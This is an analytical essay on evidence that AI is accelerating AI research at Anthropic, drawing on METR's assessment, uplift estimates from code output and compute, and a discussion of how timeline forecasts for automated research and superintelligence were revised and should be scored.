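METR's main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) quote METR's plainer summary that Anthropic appeared to have made as much benchmark progress in one year as in the previous two. METR could date unreleased models by the day most employees gained access, so the trend includes them.

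The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the later rise look too large. If that earlier progress was about a third faster than the scores suggested, 1.9 becomes 1.4. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case the combined trend could be misleading. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated and consist mostly of well-specified tasks.

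METR's overall judgement of "around twice" also draws on the redacted evidence. The team was not unanimous, and said it would not be surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. That percentage is a guess, and Anthropic's own staff had no agreed view. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

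So far AI mostly helps people do research. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they now try far more ideas. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though staff described early signs that this might change soon.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

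Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report.

Her argument begins with the two sources of a model's ability, better software and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to supply the whole acceleration. Let p be the overall pace compared with the past, and c the share of past progress that came from training compute. Then

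pace of software progress = (p − c) ÷ (1 − c)

Cotra estimates that software progress must be 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, the range the formula gives if c is between a third and a half. She widens the range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

If labour and experimental compute matter equally to software progress, and experimental compute stays on its old trend, the labour uplift must be the square of the speedup in software progress. That puts the uplift between 4 and 9. The table applies the same reasoning to other paces that METR considered possible, assuming that AI caused the whole acceleration.

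| Overall pace | Software pace needed | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.6 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 | 6.3 to 9 |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 | 16 to 25 |

These figures apply when the acceleration starts. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster, so researchers need more and more help to keep up the new pace. If the necessary uplift starts at 6 and grows by 10% each month, it passes 10 after about five and a half months. Cotra estimates that the uplift needed by now is about 10, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

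A tenfold uplift is worth more than having ten times as many researchers, because the extra researchers would duplicate some of one another's work. Cotra compares the uplift to living through ten days for every day that passes outside the company. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people.

Her arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the starting pace. If the figure for all developers is the right one, the uplift needed at the start falls to about 3.

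### Twelve times faster, by their own account

Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff report a similar figure. Their average estimate in October was that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. But Anthropic collected these estimates through informal Slack polls, with emoji as votes, and METR treated them as very loose evidence.

An earlier Anthropic survey, in March, had a median answer of 4. Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, wanted to know what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it. He also suggested that the company ask its senior researchers to estimate something more precisely defined.

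METR's 2025 trial of open-source developers shows how wrong such reports can be. METR randomly chose which programming tasks the developers could use AI for. They thought AI had sped them up by about 20%, but on average it had slowed them down by about 20%, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of roughly 1.5. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, attributes part of the error to inexperience with AI, which hardly applies to Anthropic's staff today. Dividing 12 by 1.5 would still leave 8, but there is no reason to expect the same error with different people and much better tools.

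By early 2026, the tools had improved so much that METR could no longer run this kind of trial properly. In February it reported that it was gathering new data on how AI speeds up software developers (METR, 2026), but according to Kwa, developers' preference for using AI ruled out a randomised comparison. The developers who gain most from AI have the strongest reason to refuse to work without it, so a trial of those who remain would probably underestimate the benefit, whereas developers' own reports in 2025 had overestimated it.

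Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey published by METR (2026) in May, participants reported a median speed-up of 3 times, but an increase of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. Kwa gives examples of work that can account for the difference, such as a diagram of every dependency between a project's tasks, which people at METR would never have bothered to program by hand. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

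Self-reports are also poor evidence when they suggest that AI is not helping much. In February, Anthropic cited a staff survey as evidence that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) replied that the survey had too few participants and overly coarse answer options, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about risk, but mainly because of other evidence.

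At the end of November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) described a way around the problem of people refusing to work without AI. Everyone in the pilot used AI, but METR randomly gave each person either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This method measures the gain from one model to another without asking anyone how productive they feel. However, the pilot covers only one task, with a result that a computer can easily check, and it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI.

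### An estimate from lines of code

Kwa's July note takes another approach that avoids asking people for their impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic model gives

labour uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The uplift depends little on whether coding can replace other research work. If the two are strong complements, researchers with fast coding tools would spend more of their time on other work and little on coding. They would have to code about 23 times as fast to produce 8 times the code in that time, and the hours saved would give an uplift of 2.75. If coding can easily replace other work, they would code nearly all day at about 4 times the old speed, and the uplift would be 3.07.

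However, the code itself may not be comparable. In the 2025 trial, developers using AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines to their completed jobs. Kwa gets an uplift of about 2 after adjusting for a middle value in that range and for AI helping less with the most important code, though his central estimate is 2.5. He thinks an uplift of about 3.5 would double the speed of research. This is lower than Cotra's figure because he doesn't count training compute's contribution to overall progress or the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

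Under Kwa's formula, if AI sped up only coding, Cotra's tenfold uplift would require the company to produce 100 times as much code as before. Even if code output had doubled again by October, to 16 times the old level, researchers would have to do everything else about six times as fast. But in April, Anthropic said the acceleration was concentrated in carrying out engineering work, not in research judgement. If Cotra's figure is right, either AI's help with the rest of research grew very quickly after April, or something besides labour contributed to the faster pace.

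### Who supplied the computing power?

That something could be compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips as well. He uses Greenblatt's formula for labour and compute. If AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company also supplies K times the research compute, then

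speed of research = K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

On a logarithmic scale, AI labour accounts for 55% of that increase and compute for 45%. If the 80% that METR credited to AI is split the same way, AI labour accounts for 44% and research compute for 36%, with the other 20% unexplained.

This would also make the necessary labour uplift much smaller. Under Greenblatt's formula, making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes an uplift of 5.3 if research compute stays on its old path, but only 2.5 if compute rises to 2.5 times that path. The lower figure matches Kwa's central estimate, although his estimate is for an earlier quarter and covers only coding.

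When METR said that compute did not cause the acceleration, it meant training compute. Tadepalli notes that this did not rule out growth in compute for experiments. *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (Barlark, 2026), an AI-written account of Tadepalli's post, relays one Anthropic researcher's comment that code was no longer a bottleneck, leaving only ideas and compute. METR also expected no significant shortage of experimental compute over the following year, which Tadepalli takes to mean that Anthropic can keep adding more.

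His calculation assumes that extra compute always costs the company the same. By his figures, AI's share would rise back to 80% if each doubling made further compute about 2.5 times as costly. A steep increase is plausible. In 2024, an estimated 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments. If Anthropic is similar, cancelling every final training run would give experiments only about 11% more compute. Any more would have to come from new chips or from compute now used to serve paying customers.

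Part of the disagreement is about how much of the speed-up to credit to AI. METR may have credited AI with the extra experiments because Anthropic would have had too few people to run them without it, and Tadepalli considers this reading plausible. But forecasters need to separate the effect of AI labour from the effect of additional chips. If AI labour alone caused the speed-up, better models can continue it on the chips Anthropic already has. If half of it needed more chips, the pace will also depend on how many Anthropic can buy.

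Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic has not published how much its research compute grew beyond its earlier trend. Partway through METR's assessment, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between improving its models' capabilities and making them safer. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has since proposed publishing regular figures on how AI companies allocate compute. Figures that separated compute for experiments from compute for training and customer use would answer most of Tadepalli's question.

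### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI have found

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up the company's progress. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

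A few weeks later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI much more credit, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* by The News International (2026). Both statements could be true. Ideas get harder to find, so a company can need AI's help just to keep progress at its old rate. In that case, AI would be contributing a great deal without any visible acceleration. Kavukcuoglu may also have been using a loose definition or promoting his company's models. No outside group has published an assessment of Google DeepMind like METR's.

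*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) examines the research tasks that OpenAI's staff give to AI agents. It estimates that in October the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices.

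A rise from 23% to 46% in seven months multiplies the odds of success by 2.9. Under the simple rule that the odds equal the time horizon divided by task length, the time horizon doubled about every 4.6 months. This is somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months, and the comparison assumes that staff handed over equally difficult tasks in both months.

The figure measures how well AI does pieces of research, not how fast OpenAI's models improve. An agent that finishes half of the three-hour tasks saves much less than half of a researcher's time if someone has to check every result. OpenAI's evidence therefore shows AI becoming more useful in research, and Google DeepMind's shows that this can happen without making the overall trend steeper. An outside evaluator has measured an acceleration for only one of the three companies, Anthropic.

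### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic has promised to watch for this kind of acceleration. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a published set of rules for managing dangerous capabilities, defines a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

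In April, Anthropic said that it was well short of a sustained doubling in the pace of research due to AI. In its public risk report in August, it said research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall acceleration had passed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

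METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and said the public report understated the acceleration.

Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, based on METR's report and the wording of the policy.

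The strongest objection to her view is about METR's baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. That period may also have been slow for Anthropic. If the fastest sustained rate was only 10% above the average, METR's figure of 1.9 falls to 1.7. A second objection, based on Tadepalli's argument, is that some of the acceleration may come from faster growth in research compute.

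Other parts of the policy's wording support Cotra. The policy requires only that AI is a plausible cause, and Anthropic meets the first condition even if it only expects to reach twice the old rate. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration over the next year. The published benchmark figures alone do not establish that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but they make it hard to argue that it is clearly below it.

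### A faster pace, or one that keeps getting faster

Mythos produced a large jump in April, which could have been a single gain followed by a return to the old rate. According to Mowshowitz, that explanation still fits the public models alone. The unreleased models make it less likely because they continue the faster trend. Including them raised the estimated pace from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the old rate.

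That is evidence for a lasting change in speed, but not yet for compounding. METR's main estimate compares one rate before October 2025 with one rate after it, so it can't show whether progress was still speeding up during the later period. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 doesn't show this either, since it came from adding models to the data.

The evidence that AI's help has been growing is better. Code output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, then 5.8 times and 8 times in the next two quarters. Kwa's formula converts these figures to labour uplifts of about 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8. If the code is comparable across quarters, AI helped more each quarter, though the second increase was smaller than the first. Cotra's reasoning implies that some of that growth would be needed just to maintain the new pace as ideas get harder to find. Compounding requires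 the uplift to grow faster than that, and no public evidence measures whether it does.

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no bottlenecks, which makes this warning harder to dismiss, but the details behind that finding are redacted. Even if there are no bottlenecks, the returns to research may be too low for each gain to produce a larger one.

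The next table shows how much progress three possible paths would bring, measured in years at the old rate. In the last path, the pace doubles again, smoothly, over the coming year.

| Pace from now on | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to the old rate | 0.5 years | 1 year |
| Stays at twice the old rate | 1 year | 2 years |
| Rises from twice to four times the old rate | 1.2 years | 2.9 years |

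After six months of new models, the first two paths would differ by a factor of two, which could be enough to show whether the faster pace had ended. The second and third would differ by only 20%. METR's current interval for the pace runs from 1.5 to 2.8 even with a year of data from inside the company, so an outside evaluator would probably need most of another year to tell a steady doubling from the start of a compounding loop.

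## How should near-term forecasts be made, revised and scored?

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts three times in 2026 and explained each revision. In August, its most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. In November, the group concluded that this had happened.

### Three revisions in eight months

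The group forecasts three milestones. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly AI so good that the company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

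The table shows each forecaster's median date for an Automated Coder.

| Forecast made | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April change mainly to METR's enlarged test and to newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant four-month doubling time, lowering that requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his total April revision.

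The uncertain finishing line led the group to look for other methods. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, said it was unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added one method based on revenue and another, their favourite, based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

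months to go = T · log2((U_end − 1) ÷ (U_now − 1))

Kokotajlo put today's uplift at 2, the uplift at the milestone at 20 and the doubling time T at 5 months. The uplift's excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months and puts the milestone in May 2028. That date depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. If today's uplift were 4, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in April, the date would be September 2027. If it were 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the date would be the spring of 2030.

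Kokotajlo found it striking that the time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave him nearly the same date. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views. The forecasters also adjusted their models' results by judgment. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He had done the same in 2025, forecasting 2030 when his model gave December 2028, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. Halstead thought a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%.

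### What changed in November

METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is close to 2^0.8. They now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. They compared several methods:

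| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report, as an exponential | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its R&D | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
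| Use Tom Davidson's simple growth model, assuming that software progress feeds on itself | some time in 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the group's full model with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method starts with many simulated futures, which the AI Futures Model generates by drawing its uncertain inputs at random. The group discarded the futures that didn't match the new estimate and took the median date from the rest. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the median date moved later because AI's contribution grew more slowly in the remaining futures.

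The dates seem to agree fairly well, spanning about sixteen months. However, most of the methods rely on METR's study or on data from Anthropic, so an error in either would move several dates at once.

### Sound updating, or a model that explains little?

A large revision can be justified, since a forecast ought to change after an event to which it assigned less than a 4% chance. The group had also published very wide ranges. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% range for an Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, Halstead's ran to 2050 and Lifland's to 2070. A median can move by a year or more without contradicting ranges this wide.

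Forecasts can also be tested by the direction of past revisions, because if forecasters use all their evidence, nobody should be able to predict which way they will revise next. Kokotajlo has revised in both directions. His median for an intelligence explosion went from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing its scenario, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reported that improvements to the model since April had pushed back the median for full coding automation by roughly three to five years. Three revisions towards earlier dates followed in 2026. This doesn't look like a steady bias. But if remodelling alone can move a date by three to five years, the date depends at least as much on how the group builds its model as on the latest AI results.

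*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that many people who updated in November should have done so earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal progress, and Mowshowitz asks what anyone had expected METR to report from inside Anthropic. He has a point, since Anthropic had said in its August risk report that its research was significantly faster. Still, an outside assessment is stronger evidence than a company's own account, so some further updating was justified.

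The elimination method is harder to defend. It treats METR's estimate as exact, although METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of only 1.3. It then uses the model to predict what happens next, although the model had just failed to predict the present. Suppose the model originally made a 1.3-fold speed-up ten times as likely as a 1.7-fold one, and METR's evidence fits 1.7 three times as well as 1.3. Someone who trusted the model would still think 1.3 more than three times as likely as 1.7. To accept 1.7, they would have to distrust the model so much that they had little reason to believe its date of February 2027.

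The simple extrapolations are less exposed to this problem, and they still give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They justify moving a forecast earlier, but not making it very precise. Lifland and colleagues say they looked for what went wrong with the model and reached no strong conclusions.

AI's contribution to research is also an unstable basis for forecasts. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that when the group graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025, it estimated this uplift at only 17% of the predicted level. By November, the group thought the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Some of that reversal may be real, but some probably comes from new ways of estimating a number that nobody can observe directly.

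### Those who moved and those who didn't

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies do not slow down, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his main worry from the interview, which is that AI companies are increasingly automating AI development.

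In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says he now expects superintelligence by 2030, after arguing for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. Häggström (2026) writes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that hearing Christiano's interview shortened his own timelines further. These forecasts are not independent. Mowshowitz describes both Christiano's predictions and the AI Futures Project's as reactions to METR's report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

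Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He thinks some people have gone too far by expecting superintelligence in 2027.

Karthik Tadepalli's first account of METR's report largely endorsed it, but his *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) argues that people are updating too quickly. METR studied the automation of AI research, whereas much of the dispute is about whether automated research would lead to AI that beats experts at everything else. That may require data from outside AI research, which is slow to collect. To use invented numbers, if the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by a given date rises from 20% to 50%, but the chance that broader superiority quickly follows stays at 20%, the chance of both rises only from 4% to 10%.

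Tadepalli also doubts his earlier estimate that AI has made Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast. In Greenblatt's formula, a sevenfold labour uplift makes research 7^0.55, or 2.9, times as fast. Losing 91% of its experimental compute would slow a company's research by the same factor, so the company should be willing to give up as much as 91% of that compute to keep AI. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would disagree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3.

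The comparison is good, but 1.3 is too low an estimate of AI's total contribution because OpenAI asked about the gain over GPT-5.2, already a capable model, rather than over no AI.

Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind's latest models have caught up with its rivals' public models, although its figures on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. He would not have expected this if AI's help with research determined which company led. He acknowledges that Google DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models.

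Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a 10% to 20% chance that software progress will reinforce itself for many orders of magnitude within three years. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he says the evidence doesn't justify a higher probability, and his median forecast for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo replies that fully automated AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that weaknesses such as models' need for huge amounts of data would then disappear quickly.

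Naam bases his scepticism on companies' records of real work. He calculates that the time horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were 111 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally, and 114 times as long as Google's.

### Which trend, and from what date?

Cotra concluded from her miss that she should have extended the latest year's trend instead of the seven-year one. A forecast from August 2025 can roughly test that advice. Greenblatt had just estimated doubling times of 210 days historically, 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. METR then estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, and later raised that estimate by 55%. The table extends each trend from GPT-5's release to 20 November 2026.

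| Doubling time | From the original figure | From the revised figure |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 11 hours | 17 hours |
| 185 days | 13 hours | 21 hours |
| 135 days | 25 hours | 40 hours |

METR reported up to 27 hours. The long-run trend gives too low a forecast from either starting point, so the recent trends were the better guide. But we can't tell from this test whether 135 days was exactly right, because the answer depends on the starting figure and METR has since changed its tasks.

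Giving more weight to recent data is different from assuming a speed-up that has not yet appeared. Before the 2025 results came in, Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached about two hours.

The date assigned to the starting level needs as much care as the level itself. In Anthropic's staff surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. But the later survey followed the release of Mythos, which was above the company's long-term trend. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* corrected for this by dating Mythos about five and a half months later, when a model that good would have been due on the long-term trend, which lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months. Without this correction, a forecaster would mistake one unusually good model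 for a permanently faster rate.

A forecast shouldn't rely on a single curve, because several predicted almost equally well in Epoch AI's tests. The AI Futures Project combines its time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods, and each forecaster chooses the weights. Combining methods doesn't correct a fault they all share, but it keeps the forecast from depending entirely on one assumption about the curve.

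### An illustration: twelve months from 27 hours

Suppose a forecaster starts from the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported and uses judgement to weight three curves. The latest trend gets half the weight, a return to the old rate gets a quarter, and a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last gets the remaining quarter.

| Curve | Weight | After 6 months | After 12 months |
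|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 25% | 49 hours | 89 hours |
| Doubles every 3.6 months | 50% | 86 hours | 272 hours |
| First doubling takes 3.6 months, each later one 10% less | 25% | 90 hours | 389 hours |

Real measurements will scatter around any curve. If the scatter is assumed to be bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings, 95% of measurements will fall within a factor of 2.3 of the curve. The combined forecast for twelve months ahead then has a median of about 250 hours and an 80% interval from 80 to 510 hours. The interval is wide mainly because the curves differ. Using the 3.6-month curve alone would narrow it to 160 to 460 hours, but would ignore a slowdown that the forecaster gave a one-in-four chance.

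After six months, METR publishes a new result. Each curve's weight changes according to how well the curve predicted that result:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−½ · (miss in doublings ÷ 0.6)²)

The forecaster then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. The next table shows three possible results, with rounded weights.

| Result at 6 months | 7-month curve | 3.6-month curve | Shrinking doublings | New median for month 12 | New 80% interval |
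|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 45% | 39% | 17% | 180 hours | 65 to 460 |
| 90 hours | 10% | 60% | 30% | 290 hours | 120 to 530 |
| 150 hours | 2% | 62% | 36% | 310 hours | 170 to 550 |

One measurement gives a good deal of evidence about whether growth has slowed, but almost none about whether it is accelerating. A result of 90 hours matches the accelerating curve almost exactly, yet the steady 3.6-month curve remains twice as likely because it predicted 86 hours.

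A result of 150 hours would be harder to interpret, because the original mixture gave only about a 7% chance to a result that high or higher, and none of its three curves predicted anything close. The formula would still divide all the weight among those curves, much as the AI Futures Project's elimination method is limited to futures its model already contains. The forecaster should then check the starting level and consider a curve other than those three.

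The same mixture can also forecast when the time horizon will reach a given length. It reaches one working month (167 hours) in August 2027 if doubling times keep shrinking, in early September 2027 if they stay at 3.6 months, and around the start of June 2028 at the old rate. The two faster curves differ by 43% in their levels for November 2027, but by only about three weeks in when they reach one working month. Publishing both level and date forecasts shows readers which conclusions depend on acceleration.

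New results can quickly overtake a forecast. Mythos overtook the LEAP panel's time-horizon survey within three weeks, and METR's report overtook the AI Futures Project's August numbers in under three months. Forecasters can revise after each major model as well as on a fixed schedule, but they should keep the old versions public. Otherwise, people will be able to score only the latest forecast, which was made with the most information.

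### Scoring errors as ratios

Suppose the true time horizon is 270 hours. One forecaster predicted 90 and another predicted 810, so both were wrong by a factor of three and missed equally on a logarithmic scale. Measured in hours, however, the lower forecast missed by only 180 and the higher one by 540. The latest forecasts also dominate any average of errors in hours, because time horizons keep growing.

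Epidemic forecasters have the same problem. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse et al., 2023) recommends taking logarithms of both the forecasts and the outcomes before scoring them, so that the score reflects how well a forecaster predicted the growth rate. Rescoring forecasts from Europe's Covid-19 forecasting hub this way changed the ranking of the models. The new scores penalized models less for missing the downturn after a peak and more for missing the start of an upswing, which is the error made by AI forecasters who failed to notice the faster trend of 2024.

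A score should also reward an honest range. One that Bosse and colleagues used, the continuous ranked probability score, does this:

score = average |log X − log y| − ½ · average |log X − log X′|

Here y is the outcome, and X and X′ are independent random draws from the forecast. The first term grows when the forecast lies far from the outcome. The second compensates for the forecast's spread, so forecasters do best on average by giving the range they really believe. Lower scores are better.

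Applied to the illustration, with logarithms to base 2, the score shows what mixing costs:

| Outcome after 12 months | 3.6-month curve alone | Mixture of three |
|---|---|---|
| 90 hours | 1.26 | 0.88 |
| 270 hours | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 400 hours | 0.33 | 0.43 |

The mixture scores about 0.1 worse if fast growth continues and about 0.4 better if growth returns to the old rate, so it is worth using if the chance of a return is above roughly one in five.

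Yes-or-no milestones need a different score, and one outcome is only weak evidence about whose forecasts are better. Suppose Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion within three years and Erdil gives 15%. An explosion in that period would be about 3.3 times as likely on Kokotajlo's view as on Erdil's, and the absence of one would be only 1.7 times as likely on Erdil's view as on Kokotajlo's. Smaller predictions with earlier dates would be more informative. Erdil has offered some for 2027, including AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

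### Forecasts with conditions people can check

The AI Futures Project's dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, and Christiano's one-in-three chance assumes that they don't slow down. These assumptions are useful for asking what AI could do without new restrictions. But if there is no Superhuman AI Researcher by 2028, a forecaster can say that companies held back, and critics will have trouble proving otherwise. Stating in advance what counts as a slowdown would help, such as a public agreement to pause training or a fall in the compute a company spends on research.

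Conditional forecasts can also isolate a disagreement. Tadepalli thinks that extra compute for experiments explains about as much of Anthropic's acceleration as AI labour does. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling that compute makes software progress 2^0.45, or 1.37, times as fast. With a third of all progress coming from larger training runs, overall progress becomes about 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project could each forecast Anthropic's pace for two cases, one where its research compute stays on trend and one where it grows twice as fast. If Anthropic then published its compute figures, only the forecasts for the case that occurred would need to be scored.

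The project's milestones could become easier to check in the same way. A company is unlikely to fire all its researchers to prove that a Superhuman AI Researcher exists. But OpenAI has asked its staff how much of their team they would give up to keep the best current AI. If companies asked this question every few months, always comparing the latest AI with no AI, forecasters could predict the next answer and find out within a quarter whether they were right.
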